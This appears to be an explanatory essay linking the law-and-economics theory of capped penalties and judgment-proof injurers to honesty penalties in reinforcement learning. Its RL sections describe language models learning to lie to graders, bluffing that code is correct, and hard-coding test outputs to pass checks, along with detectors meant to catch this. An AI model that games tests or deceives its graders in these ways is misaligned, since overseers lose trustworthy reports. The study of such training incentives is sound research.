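# Limited liability and capped penalties in deterrence theory and in reinforcement learning

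## How penalties deter: gain, detection and severity

Deterrence theory, a part of law and economics, studies how the prospect of a penalty changes people's behavior. Its central quantity is the expected penalty, which is the probability that the authorities catch and punish a violation times the penalty the violator actually bears. Most penalties have a ceiling. A court can take no more from an offender than the offender owns, and a shareholder of a failed company loses no more than the price of the shares. Economists call such a limit on a party's loss limited liability, whether it comes from a rule or from a plain fact.

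Penalties also occur in reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that train an AI system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more frequent. A developer who wants a language model to stop lying or cheating can use an honesty penalty, which subtracts points whenever a detector judges an output dishonest. Many training programs cut off or rescale extreme scores, so an honesty penalty can have a ceiling as well, and doubling the number in the code does not necessarily double its effect. Both cases involve the same comparison between the gain from a violation and the penalty for it, taking into account how often violations are detected.

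### The offender's condition

Let g be the gain, meaning what the offender gets from the violation beyond what honest conduct would bring. Let q be the probability that the authorities catch and penalize the violation, and F the penalty. An offender who cares only about average outcomes weighs g against q times F, and the penalty deters when

q × F > g.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) base their survey of the field, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, on this comparison. They trace the framework to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its first formal economic statement to Gary Becker in 1968. The condition assumes that people are risk neutral, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 10,000 dollars deters them as much as a certain loss of 1,000 dollars. A smaller expected penalty is enough to deter people who dislike risk.

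Dividing by q shows that F must exceed g/q, the deterrence threshold, to make the violation unprofitable. When detection is rare, the penalty must be many times the gain. Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s that put the likelihood of arrest for burglary at 13.8 percent. At that rate the penalty would have to be worth more than seven times the gain, and more still because an arrest does not always end in punishment. For income tax, the audit rate was 1.7 percent and the usual civil penalty was 20 percent of the underpayment. A taxpayer who underpaid by one dollar would owe $1.20 in tax and penalty if caught, and could therefore expect to pay about two cents on average. Even if every audit found the underpayment, the total owed on discovery would have had to be about $59 to cancel the gain.

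If the penalty cannot exceed a maximum, F_max, then severity can make up for rare detection only up to that limit, and deterrence requires a detection probability q greater than g/F_max. Suppose a firm saves 1,000 dollars by dumping its waste instead of carting it to a disposal site. If the firm can pay at most 5,000 dollars, inspectors must catch more than one dumping in five to deter it. If it can pay at most 2,000, they must catch more than half. If it has only 800 dollars, the ratio is 1.25, which is higher than any probability, so the firm gains 200 dollars by dumping even if it is certain to be caught.

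That last case depends on whether the gain can go toward the fine. Polinsky and Shavell assume, to keep the model simple, that it cannot. If a court could seize the saved 1,000 dollars along with the firm's other 800 dollars, the maximum fine would rise to 1,800 dollars and a detection rate above 56 percent would deter again. Becker's argument for very high fines and rare policing depends on F having plenty of room to rise, which the ratio g/F_max measures.

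Enforcement also hits the innocent. Let f be the probability that someone who behaves honestly suffers the penalty anyway. Honest conduct then has an expected cost of f times F, and only the difference between the two risks deters:

(q − f) × F > g.

Suppose the police stop one driver in ten for a blood-alcohol test that misses 20 percent of drunk drivers and wrongly implicates 5 percent of sober ones. A drunk driver faces a penalty with probability 0.08 and a sober driver with probability 0.005, so deterrence depends on the difference, 0.075. In their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit the economist Png with stressing that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. Wrongful convictions do so because they lower the benefit of obeying the law, even though they make the system harsher.

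### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation and then drawing one at random. In RL, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every output for each prompt. Training repeats the following steps many times. The training program samples an output from the policy, and a grader gives that output a reward, which is a single number. The program calculates the advantage by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually receives on that prompt. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

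The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains a second network of roughly the policy's size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 of them in that work) and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of an output is then

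(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A positive advantage means that an output scored above its group's mean, and a negative one means that it scored below, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The division changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. Reinforcement therefore depends on how an output's score compares with those of other outputs from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. If every output in the group earns 1, none is reinforced.

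This can teach a model to lie. Suppose a group has eight outputs, of which four are lies that fool the grader and earn 1 each. The other four are honest attempts, of which one succeeds and earns 1 while three fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.625. Before the division, each lie has an advantage of +0.375 and the honest attempts average −0.375, so the update makes lying more probable. If a perfect detector subtracts 1 from every lie, the lies earn 0 and the mean drops to 0.125. Each lie then has an advantage of −0.125 and the honest attempts average +0.125, so the update favors honesty even though three of the four honest attempts fail.

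### The threshold for an honesty penalty

Real detectors make mistakes, and the size of the penalty is up to the developer. The usual way to write the penalized reward is

R − λψ,

where R is the task reward, ψ is the detector's score between 0 (looks honest) and 1 (looks dishonest), and λ is the penalty weight. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained an eight-billion-parameter coding model on a reward of exactly this form. There R was 1 if the program passed the visible tests and 0 if it failed, and ψ came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal states while it writes. The dishonest route was to hard-code the expected outputs or to special-case the visible inputs.

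Suppose a successful lie earns a task reward of 1 and honest work earns h on average. The detector flags a lie with probability q and an honest output with probability f, and a flag means ψ = 1. This f is the ordinary false-positive rate. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) defines it as the share of truthful responses that a lie detector wrongly flags, and in one of the training variants studied there those responses receive the same negative reward as flagged lies. On average, then,

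a lie earns 1 − λq,

honest work earns h − λf.

Lying stops paying when the lower line exceeds the upper one. Collecting the λ terms on one side gives λ(q − f) > 1 − h, and so, provided that q is larger than f,

λ > (1 − h)/(q − f).

This is the legal condition that allows for errors, rearranged. The gain g is 1 − h, because honest work would have yielded h anyway, and λ replaces F.

With h = 0.3, q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the threshold for the penalty weight λ is 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82, where lies and honest work both earn about 0.26 on average. At λ = 0.5, a lie earns 0.55 on average and honest work earns 0.275, so lying still earns more even though the detector catches nine lies in ten. At λ = 2, a lie earns −0.8 on average and honest work earns 0.2.

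The denominator does most of the damage when detection is poor. Keeping h at 0.3 and f at 0.05 and letting q fall gives:

| Detection probability q | λ at which lying stops paying | Average reward of honest work at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 4.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 14 | −0.40 |
| 0.06 | 70 | −3.20 |
| 0.05 | none | – |

When q equals f, a heavier penalty lowers the rewards for honesty and lying by the same amount, so lying keeps its full advantage. If q falls below f, the penalty favors lying. Polinsky and Shavell's legal model excludes both cases by assuming that a court is always more likely to convict a guilty person than an innocent one. A detector used in training may not meet this condition. The right-hand column shows a problem that arises earlier. Once honest work earns less than zero on average, an empty answer that earns 0 and is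 not flagged does better than both honesty and lying. Jiang and colleagues saw some policies stop submitting code.

The formula also works for a detector that gives graded scores, with q and f as the mean scores of dishonest and honest outputs. In one set of runs, Jiang and colleagues measured a mean score of 0.88 for cheating programs that passed the tests, 0.02 for honest programs that passed and 0.16 for programs that failed. Some problems in those runs had a deliberately wrong visible test that no honest program could pass. For these problems, h is 0 and the threshold is 1/(0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because some of the failing programs were failed attempts to cheat, which raised the 0.16. The runs used λ = 0.5, so a successful cheat received a reward of 0.56 and a failure received −0.08.

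A second detector asks the model a question about truthfulness and reads its internal state at a fixed answer. It scored the cheats at 0.69 and the failures at 0.16, which raises the threshold to about 1.9. On a problem that honest programs solve three times in ten, the first detector's f is a weighted average of 0.02 and 0.16, about 0.12, and the threshold falls to 0.92. The same λ can therefore be high enough to deter cheating on one prompt but too low on another.

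### Penalties that people read and penalties that training samples

The two conditions describe different processes, although they look alike. In the idealized legal case, an offender reads the law, estimates the odds of being caught and weighs the gain against the likely penalty before acting. Polinsky and Shavell treat people's imperfect knowledge of the odds and the penalties as a complication of the theory. Still, a legal penalty can deter just by being announced. Polinsky and Shavell show that where liability depends on fault and courts make no errors, an adequate sanction leads everyone to comply, so courts never impose it.

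Training adjusts a policy's weights according to the scores of sampled outputs, without the policy calculating expected penalties, so a penalty that no sampled output incurs has no effect. The runs of Jiang and colleagues lasted 120 steps with eight attempts each, or 960 attempts. Suppose that every attempt in a run of that length is a lie, the detector catches one lie in a thousand, and λ is 2,000. The expected penalty per lie is 2, twice what the lie earns, so an offender who weighed the two would stay honest. But there is about a 38 percent chance that the detector flags none of the 960 lies, and the policy would then train exactly as if λ were zero.

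Detection is also not enough, because an advantage compares the rewards of different answers, so a group must contain both honest and dishonest ones. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive how strongly one prompt pushes the policy toward the honest answer in a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If x is the probability of the honest answer and n is the group size, the expected push is (n − 1) × x(1 − x) × the difference in average reward between the two answers. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when both answers are equally common. At x = 0.01 the push is about 25 times weaker than at x = 0.5, whatever the difference in reward. With eight samples per prompt, a policy that is honest 1 percent of the time will produce an honest answer in fewer than 8 percent of groups.

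Even so, comparing average rewards predicts quite well which behavior training produces. Bottman and Oblomkov gave small language models a sure reward b for a bluff that nobody could check, such as declaring a program correct. An honest attempt, such as reporting a bug with an input meant to expose it, earned r only if the attempt succeeded, which happened with probability p. Comparing the averages predicts that honesty survives when p × r exceeds b. Across seven conditions (logic puzzles, two coding models and school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know"), honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run above that threshold. In six of the seven conditions, they could place the turning point between two tested payoffs. The predicted value fell within that interval in four conditions and above it in two.

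The exceptions come from learning. A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that both rewards had the same expected value at the start. At 95 percent of the threshold, all four runs with the checker on one set of logic puzzles slid toward bluffing and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honesty, while honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. An offender who calculated only once, at the start, would have no reason to treat the two schemes differently. With the checker, the model's honest attempts improved and earned more reward while the samples still contained enough of them to reinforce.

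In the notation above, h changes during training. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.6 with the same detector, the required λ drops from 0.82 to 0.47. The detection probability can also fall if training shifts the policy toward lies that the detector misses. Updates on one prompt also affect behavior on others. Reinforcing the verdict "Correct" on correct programs makes it more probable on buggy programs as well. Bottman and Oblomkov found that runs just above the threshold moved toward bluffing at first for this reason.

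The threshold therefore shifts during training, and the developer's most convenient response is to set λ well above it. The legislator's equivalent is a larger F. Both responses work only if the increase still has an effect. If raising λ above some λ_max does not change the training signal, the detector must be accurate enough that q − f, the gap between the two flag rates, exceeds (1 − h)/λ_max. With h = 0.3 and a ceiling of 1, the gap must be more than 0.7. With a ceiling of 0.5, it would have to be more than 1.4, which is impossible because the gap between two rates cannot exceed 1.

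## The maximal fine and the limit of an offender's wealth

Catching offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) used this difference to argue for high fines and sparse policing. Offenders' wealth limits how far a government can follow this argument.

### Trading detection for severity

Becker starts by adding up three losses that offenses cause society. The first is the net damage, which is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. The second is the cost of catching and convicting people, which came to more than 3 billion dollars for American police and courts in 1965. The third is the loss from punishment, which is close to zero for fines because the offender's money goes to someone else. Prison creates a larger loss because the prisoner's suffering benefits nobody and the public also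 pays for guards and buildings.

If offenders are risk neutral, only the expected penalty q × F matters to them, where q is the probability of detection and F is the fine. If the government halves q and doubles F, the expected penalty stays the same, so the same people offend and do the same damage. The only change is that the government spends less on detection. It can repeat this step with the same result, and Becker concludes that for risk-neutral offenders the total loss is smallest when q is close to zero and F is correspondingly large.

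Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, explicitly add the limit that nobody can pay more than their wealth, W. They show that a policy with a fine F below W cannot be the best one. Raising the fine to W and lowering the probability of detection from q to qF/W keeps the expected fine at qF, so behavior does not change but enforcement costs less. The best fine is therefore the maximal fine, which equals the offender's entire wealth. Once the fine reaches that level, any further cut in detection weakens deterrence.

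Suppose a violation brings a gain of 500 dollars, which, as before, cannot go toward the fine. Suppose also that anyone who would only break even abstains. If offenders can pay a fine of 10,000 dollars, a detection probability of 5 percent is enough to deter them. If they own only 2,000 dollars, the probability has to rise to 25 percent. The table shows how this affects the budget of an authority that oversees 1,000 firms, pays 100 dollars per inspection and detects every violation at the firms it inspects.

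| Assets of each firm | Detection probability needed | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | $5,000 |
| $5,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | 25% | $25,000 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| $500 | 100% | $100,000 |
| $400 | none is enough | – |

A legislature might set a fine of 10,000 dollars and have 5 percent of firms inspected, overlooking that each firm owns only 2,000 dollars and can't pay more. The expected penalty is then 100 dollars, a fifth of the 500 dollars a firm gains from the offense.

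Becker doubted that offenders are risk neutral. Estimates for seven American felonies suggested that offenses respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in his theory means that offenders like risk. If they do, reducing detection and making punishment proportionately heavier leads to more offenses, and the best policy keeps both at moderate levels. The extreme conclusion, that fines should be maximal and detection rare, applies to risk-neutral offenders, and also to those who dislike risk if one ignores the burden that risk places on them.

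### Why the best policy leaves some people undeterred

Once the fine is at its maximum, the government has only q left to choose. If detection were free, the government would set q so that the expected fine equaled the harm, H. People would then break the rule only when they gained more than others lost. For example, a hungry hiker who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness may gain more than the owner loses.

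Polinsky and Shavell show that when detection costs money, the best q is lower than this. It satisfies

(H − qW) × (number of people whom a small rise in q deters) = cost of that rise.

The right side is positive, so H must be larger than qW, the expected fine. Some people therefore violate the rule even though they gain less than the harm they cause, which economists call under-deterrence. If the expected fine equaled the harm, the people only just deterred would have gained about as much as they harmed others. Deterring them has almost no net benefit, and the government can save money by letting them violate the rule.

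Suppose the harm is 1,000 dollars and everyone owns 2,000, so the maximal fine is 2,000. Gains vary evenly across the population from 0 to 2,000 dollars. Certain detection would cost 200 dollars per person, and a lower q costs proportionately less. An expected fine equal to the harm requires q = 50 percent. Cutting q to 40 percent saves 20 dollars per person and lowers the expected fine to 800 dollars. The tenth of the population with gains between 800 and 1,000 dollars then starts to offend. On average, these people do 100 dollars more harm than they gain, which is a loss of 10 dollars per person across the whole population. The cut is worth making because it saves more than that. A further cut to 30 percent would save another 20 dollars per person but cause a loss of 30, so 40 percent is the best rate.

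If everyone owned 10,000 dollars instead, the best q would be 9.6 percent and the expected fine 960 dollars. At the lower level of wealth, the government spends 80 dollars per person on detection rather than about 19, and still leaves a larger gap between the expected fine and the harm.

The result does not always hold. If nobody's gain exceeds the harm, deterring everyone may be best. Enforcement may also cost more when there are more violators, in which case lowering q can increase total enforcement costs. A more basic objection is that the calculation counts the thief's gain as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in their 2005 survey that some writers reject this, and that excluding such gains would justify more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

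Under-deterrence can also occur when detection is free and certain. The firm that owns only 800 dollars and saves 1,000 by dumping its waste comes out ahead even if a fine takes everything it owns, and it is under-deterred if the waste does more than 1,000 dollars of harm. No level of inspection would stop such violations, so the government is not tolerating them to save money. In Shavell's model of accidents, the same limit affects how much care people take.

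### One fine for rich and poor

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone has the same wealth. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) drops this assumption and finds that the optimal fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest people, and may well be lower than the wealth of most people.

To see how this happens, suppose that in the example above 30 percent of people own 2,000 dollars, 70 percent own 10,000, and the law sets one fine for all. With a fine of 10,000 dollars and detection of 10 percent, the expected fine for the richer people is 1,000 dollars, exactly the harm. The poorer people can pay only 2,000, so their expected fine is 200. Only more detection can deter more of them, and at the assumed costs the best detection rate is one in six. At that rate, a fine of 10,000 dollars would give the richer people an expected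 fine of 1,667 dollars and deter some acts that do more good than harm. A fine of 6,000 dollars brings their expected fine back to 1,000, so the best fine is less than what 70 percent of the population owns.

Anyone whose wealth is less than g/q, the gain from the offense divided by the probability of detection, will offend however high the fine. For a gain of 500 dollars, this means everyone who owns less than 10,000 dollars when the probability of detection is 5 percent, or less than 2,000 dollars when it is 25 percent. In the example with two levels of wealth, the poorer people face an expected fine of 333 dollars. A third of them would gain more than that but less than the 1,000 dollars of harm they cause, so they offend even though society would be better off if they did not.

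Polinsky and Shavell considered fines adjusted to wealth in 1984, with the same detection probability for two levels of wealth. These fines leave poorer people under-deterred, even though the best fine for them is everything they own. The best fine for richer people is higher, though not necessarily all their wealth. In the example, the separate fines would be 2,000 and 6,000 dollars, which have the same effect as a uniform fine of 6,000 dollars because the uniform fine already takes all that the poorer people have.

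### Why fines come before prison

Prison can deter a person who has no money. In the 1984 model, an offender compares the gain g with

q × (F + ax),

where x is the length of the prison term and a is the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the offender as one unit of prison time. The wealth limit applies to F but not to ax, so a prison term can supply the severity that the fine lacks.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that the government should fine offenders as much as they can pay before imprisoning them. If it imprisons offenders who still have money, it could shorten their terms slightly and raise their fines by an amount they find equally bad. The same people would offend, but they would spend less time in prison. Society would save the public cost of that time and spare prisoners the suffering, while the extra fine would transfer money to someone else.

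Suppose again that an offense gains the offender 500 dollars and is detected 5 percent of the time. Deterrence then requires a sanction as bad as losing 10,000 dollars. If the offender owns 2,000 dollars and finds each month in prison as bad as losing 2,000, five months in prison would deter, and so would a fine of 2,000 dollars plus four months. *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, 2021) puts the direct public cost of American corrections at nearly 40,000 dollars a year per detained person, or about 3,300 a month. Taking the fine first therefore saves a month of prison, or about 3,300 dollars of public money, for each offender punished, and the treasury also collects 2,000 dollars.

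The remaining four months in prison are worthwhile only if the extra deterrence prevents enough harm to justify its cost, which is the condition Polinsky and Shavell's dictionary entry sets for adding prison to a fine. Becker used the same reasoning to explain why governments imprison people mainly for serious felonies, where the harm exceeds what most offenders could ever pay. He also cited a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanors could not pay their fines. He proposed letting offenders pay in instalments, which adds some of their future income to the sum a court can take. He thought that prison terms in place of fines were often too long. New York law at the time allowed up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1,000 dollars for the same class of misdemeanor, which at the maximums equates a day in prison with a fine of less than three dollars.

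Becker inferred that offenders who can pay a fine should only be fined, and that prison is for those who cannot pay. D'Antoni and colleagues dispute this in a preliminary draft. They agree that the fine should take all of an offender's wealth when the authorities can observe it, but they find that the rich are often the ones who should also face prison. A large fine already deters many rich people, so the state has to imprison fewer of them, which lowers the cost of threatening them with prison. The argument depends on how gains from offending vary in the population. Under the pattern they consider most plausible, the government should impose either the longest prison term or none. Polinsky concluded in 2006 that the poor should instead face longer terms, using a similar model in which moderate terms can be best.

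The result reverses, and comes closer to what courts do, when offenders can hide their wealth. If the total punishment rose with wealth, rich offenders would hide their assets and appear poor. The authorities therefore have to threaten people who appear poor with at least as heavy a punishment as people who admit to being rich, and for people with little money, most of that punishment has to be prison.

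### Other reasons for fines below the maximum

Governments rarely set fines close to an offender's total wealth. *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms* (Davidson, Martin and Wilson, 2012) reports that some economists call this the "Becker conundrum" and that many of the more than 200 articles on enforcement published since 1968 try to resolve it.

One explanation is that most people dislike risk. A small chance of losing everything is worse for them than losing the average amount for certain, and this extra burden counts as a loss to society if some people still offend. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) gives an example in which everyone has 12 units of wealth and each violation does 1 unit of harm. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from a violation, and the rest would gain 1. The best policy deters only those with the small gain, using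 a fine of 9.84 and a detection probability of 0.6 percent, although people could pay about 11.9. A fine of 11.9 would deter the same people with a detection probability of only about 0.44 percent, but the remaining tenth would bear more risk, and this outweighs the saving in enforcement costs. The maximal fine remains optimal where enforcement deters everyone, because then nobody bears the risk. Kaplow adds that risk is unlikely to justify very low fines, since raising a very low fine slightly would add little risk.

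Mistaken convictions are another reason to set sanctions below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell note that when people dislike risk, the possibility of error generally lowers the best sanction. The danger of wrongful punishment can also keep people away from useful activities. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. If every crime carried the maximal penalty, the law would also give offenders no reason to choose a lesser crime. A kidnapper, for example, would face no additional punishment for killing the victim.

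In all these cases a higher fine would still increase what offenders stand to lose, but the government holds back because of the side effects. Once a fine exceeds an offender's wealth, raising it no longer increases what the offender stands to lose. Doubling a 200-dollar fine doubles the expected penalty for a driver with 5,000 dollars in the bank, but doubling a 10,000-dollar fine doesn't change the expected penalty for a firm with 2,000 dollars. To deter that firm, the government has to improve detection, use a nonmonetary sanction, or make sure that someone can pay, for instance by requiring insurance.

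Part of a fine that exceeds a firm's wealth may fall on others. Davidson and colleagues study firms that work with borrowed capital and must pay fines before they repay their lenders. Once the fine bankrupts a firm, any further increase comes out of the lenders' money. Lenders cannot tell which firms will break the rules, so they charge honest firms higher interest too. Violators borrow too much because they will not repay in full if inspectors catch them. When inspections are cheap, it is better to inspect often and keep fines low enough to avoid bankruptcies, but when inspections are expensive, fines that bankrupt violators can be worth the damage to lending.

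## The judgment-proof problem and its effect on care

Unlike illegal waste dumping, most of the harm that firms and drivers cause is accidental, and they decide beforehand how much care to take to prevent it. The law influences that decision by making them pay for the accidents they cause, up to the limit of their wealth. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court holds it liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this changes people's behavior. An injurer, meaning anyone whose activity might cause an accident, who owns $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 the same as liability of $30,000.

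### Care when assets fall short of the harm

Let x be the injurer's care, measured by what it costs in dollars, and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises but by less and less. An accident does harm L, and the injurer owns assets y, which are less than L. Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention while driving, so it is a burden on the injurer but does not use up any assets. The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes

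x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. At x*, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Shavell compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, injurers pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if their care fell short of a legal standard, which Shavell sets at x*. Under both rules, they pay at most y. A risk-neutral injurer under strict liability therefore minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)L. Shavell's first proposition is that the poorest injurers take no care under this rule, and that above some level of assets, care increases with assets. Under negligence, poor injurers behave the same way, but injurers start taking fully efficient care at some level of assets below L.

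For an example, let p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x/1000) and L = 100,000 dollars. Without care the chance of an accident is 10 percent, and each 1,000 dollars of care cuts it by about 63 percent. An extra dollar of care lowers the expected harm by p(x)L/1000 dollars. This equals one dollar when p(x) is 1 percent, so efficient care is 1000·ln(10), or about 2,303 dollars. An injurer under strict liability stops when p(x)y/1000 equals one, which gives

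x = 1000·ln(y/10,000).

An injurer with assets of 30,000 dollars spends about 1,099 dollars on care. An injurer with 10,000 dollars or less spends nothing, because even the first dollar of care would reduce expected liability by no more than a dollar.

| Assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of an accident | Care under negligence | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
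| $20,000 | $693 | 5% | $693 | 5% |
| $30,000 | $1,099 | 3.3% | $1,099 | 3.3% |
| $40,000 | $1,386 | 2.5% | $2,303 | 1% |
| $60,000 | $1,792 | 1.7% | $2,303 | 1% |
| $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% | $2,303 | 1% |

By taking less than efficient care, the injurer with 30,000 dollars saves about 1,200 dollars of effort but adds about 2,300 dollars of expected harm. Risk-averse injurers take more care than the table shows. Shavell notes that under strict liability, risk-averse injurers whose assets would just cover the harm would presumably take more care than x*.

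A chance of escaping liability reduces care in the same way as a loss of assets. If victims can identify the injurer only half the time, an injurer with 30,000 dollars expects to lose 15,000 per accident and spends only 405 dollars on care. Doubling the damages would correct for this only if the injurer had enough assets to pay them.

### Why the negligence rule holds up better

Under strict liability, the injurer with 40,000 dollars spends 1,386 dollars on care. Going up to the efficient 2,303 dollars would cost another 916 dollars and lower the chance of losing the 40,000 dollars from 2.5 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth 600 dollars, so the injurer does not take the extra care. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the same extra care removes the whole 2.5 percent risk. That is worth 1,000 dollars, so the injurer takes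 the extra care.

The wealth limit shrinks the payment under both rules. Strict liability rewards care only by making the shrunken payment less likely, whereas negligence cancels it altogether at the standard. The reward for reaching the standard is therefore large even when the payment itself is well below the harm. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the level of assets at which injurers start to comply as the y that solves

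x* = x + p(x)y,

where x is the care the injurer would take under strict liability. The left side is the cost of complying and the right side the cost of being careless, including the expected payment. In the example, the expected payment of a careless injurer with more than 10,000 dollars is always 1,000 dollars, because care rises just enough to offset the larger assets. Injurers comply once the missing care costs less than that, which happens at assets of about 36,800 dollars. Anyone poorer still finds it cheaper to be careless and risk everything.

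A lower standard would lead some of these poorer injurers to comply. If courts required only 1,609 dollars of care, which reduces the chance of an accident to 2 percent, everyone with more than about 18,400 dollars would comply. An injurer with 20,000 dollars would then more than double the care taken, and the sum of care and expected harm would fall from about 5,700 dollars to 3,600. But rich injurers would also take only the care required by the lower standard, which would increase the same sum by about 300 dollars for each of them.

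This analysis assumes that courts know the right standard and can observe how much care an injurer took. If careless injurers escape liability half the time, the assets needed for compliance in the example double to about $73,600. Wrongly holding careful injurers liable also weakens the incentive to take care, just as wrongful convictions weaken the incentive to obey the law. If courts found every careful injurer negligent after an accident, the rule would amount to strict liability.

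### Too much risky activity and too little insurance

People also decide whether to drive, drill or run a chemical plant at all. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, although the activity costs society x + p(x)L. In the example, the activity costs the injurer with 30,000 dollars about 2,100 dollars and costs society about 4,400. The injurer therefore goes ahead if the benefit is 3,000 dollars, at a loss to everyone else. Shavell illustrates this with an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm because the utility has only a hundred million to lose.

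The negligence rule does not solve this problem. Injurers who meet the standard pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so even rich ones take part in risky activities too often. In the example, a careful injurer spends 2,303 dollars on care but still imposes 1,000 dollars of expected harm on others. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) add that firms that can escape through bankruptcy are unlikely to choose the right scale of operation.

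Liability insurance could make injurers bear the full expected harm through their premiums, but those with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with 30,000 dollars buys 100,000 dollars of coverage, 70 percent of the premium pays for the 70,000 dollars that the injurer would never have had to pay. Risk-neutral injurers with assets below the harm therefore buy no insurance, even at a fair premium (one equal to the expected payout). Going uninsured costs the injurer in the example about 2,100 dollars on average, while full insurance with efficient care costs 3,303 dollars.

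Risk-averse people may still want coverage. Shavell shows that if insurers can observe care and price it, risk-averse injurers with assets below a critical level buy no insurance, while those with more insure fully and take efficient care. Suppose a person has a fixed 10 percent chance of being liable for 100,000 dollars and values wealth by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. They buy no insurance if their assets are below about 52,600 dollars.

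If insurers cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and those who do buy insurance take only partial coverage. Because coverage protects them from the consequences of carelessness, they generally do not take efficient care. Making insurance compulsory can then reduce care to zero. Under negligence, nobody in the model buys insurance, because anyone with enough assets to benefit from it does better by meeting the standard and owing nothing.

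### When injurers take too much care

Shavell assumed that care costs effort rather than money, mainly to keep the analysis simple. The economist Beard showed in 1990 that the results can change when care costs money, as when a railroad installs crossing gates. Money that an injurer spends on gates is no longer there for victims to claim. Miceli and Segerson present a simplified version in which the injurer minimizes

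x + p(x)(y − x),

as long as the remaining assets, y − x, are less than the harm. With probability p(x), the injurer would have lost the dollar spent on care anyway, so an extra dollar of care really costs only 1 − p(x). This works like a subsidy to care. If it is large enough to outweigh the missing part of the liability, the injurer spends more than x*, and the excess costs more than the harm it prevents.

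The size of the effect depends on how likely accidents are. In the example above, paying for care with money changes almost nothing. The injurer with 30,000 dollars spends 1,095 dollars instead of 1,099, and nobody spends more than about 10 dollars above the efficient 2,303. Suppose instead that accidents happen half the time without care, that care reduces the probability at the same rate as before, and that each accident does 4,000 dollars of harm. Efficient spending is then 693 dollars. A firm with 4,500 dollars spends 845, which leaves it unable to pay in full after an accident. A firm with about 4,800 dollars exceeds the efficient amount by nearly 30 percent. Richer firms spend 693, because it is cheaper for them to stay solvent and pay for the harm.

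Economists disagree about which rule produces more care in these conditions. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, agrees with Shavell that negligence produces more when care is effort, but concludes that strict liability produces more when care costs money, both for corporations and for risk-averse individuals. In Miceli and Segerson's model, the answer depends on the injurer's assets. With the numbers just given, firms that own between about 1,400 and 3,700 dollars take more care under negligence. Firms that own between 3,700 and 4,800 take more under strict liability, but their extra care is wasteful. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence leads to efficient care over a wider range of assets, and efficiency seems a better test of a rule than the amount of care alone.

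The kind of precaution also matters. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that injurers never take excessive care if precautions reduce only the size of the harm and not the probability of an accident. Sprinklers that limit fire damage are one such precaution. If the damage would exceed the owner's assets even with sprinklers, the owner loses everything either way, so the sprinklers save the owner nothing. If sprinklers would keep the owner solvent, the owner pays for all the remaining damage and has no reason to spend more than is efficient.

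Injurers may also spend money on care to avoid being sued. Miceli and Segerson assume that injurers pay their own legal costs before victims receive anything, so victims sue only if the injurer has more money left than both sides' legal costs combined. If a trial costs each side 1,000 dollars, an injurer with 2,500 dollars can avoid a lawsuit by spending 500 on care. For a somewhat richer injurer, avoiding a lawsuit this way is too expensive, so spending on care drops abruptly. Richer injurers can therefore take less care than poorer ones over some range of wealth.

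These exceptions narrow Shavell's conclusion but do not overturn it. Where accidents are rare and very costly, as with oil spills and toxic waste, the subsidy to care is tiny and the liability that firms cannot pay is large. The model then predicts too little care, and the shortfall should be worst among firms with the fewest assets.

### Keeping hazards in companies with few assets

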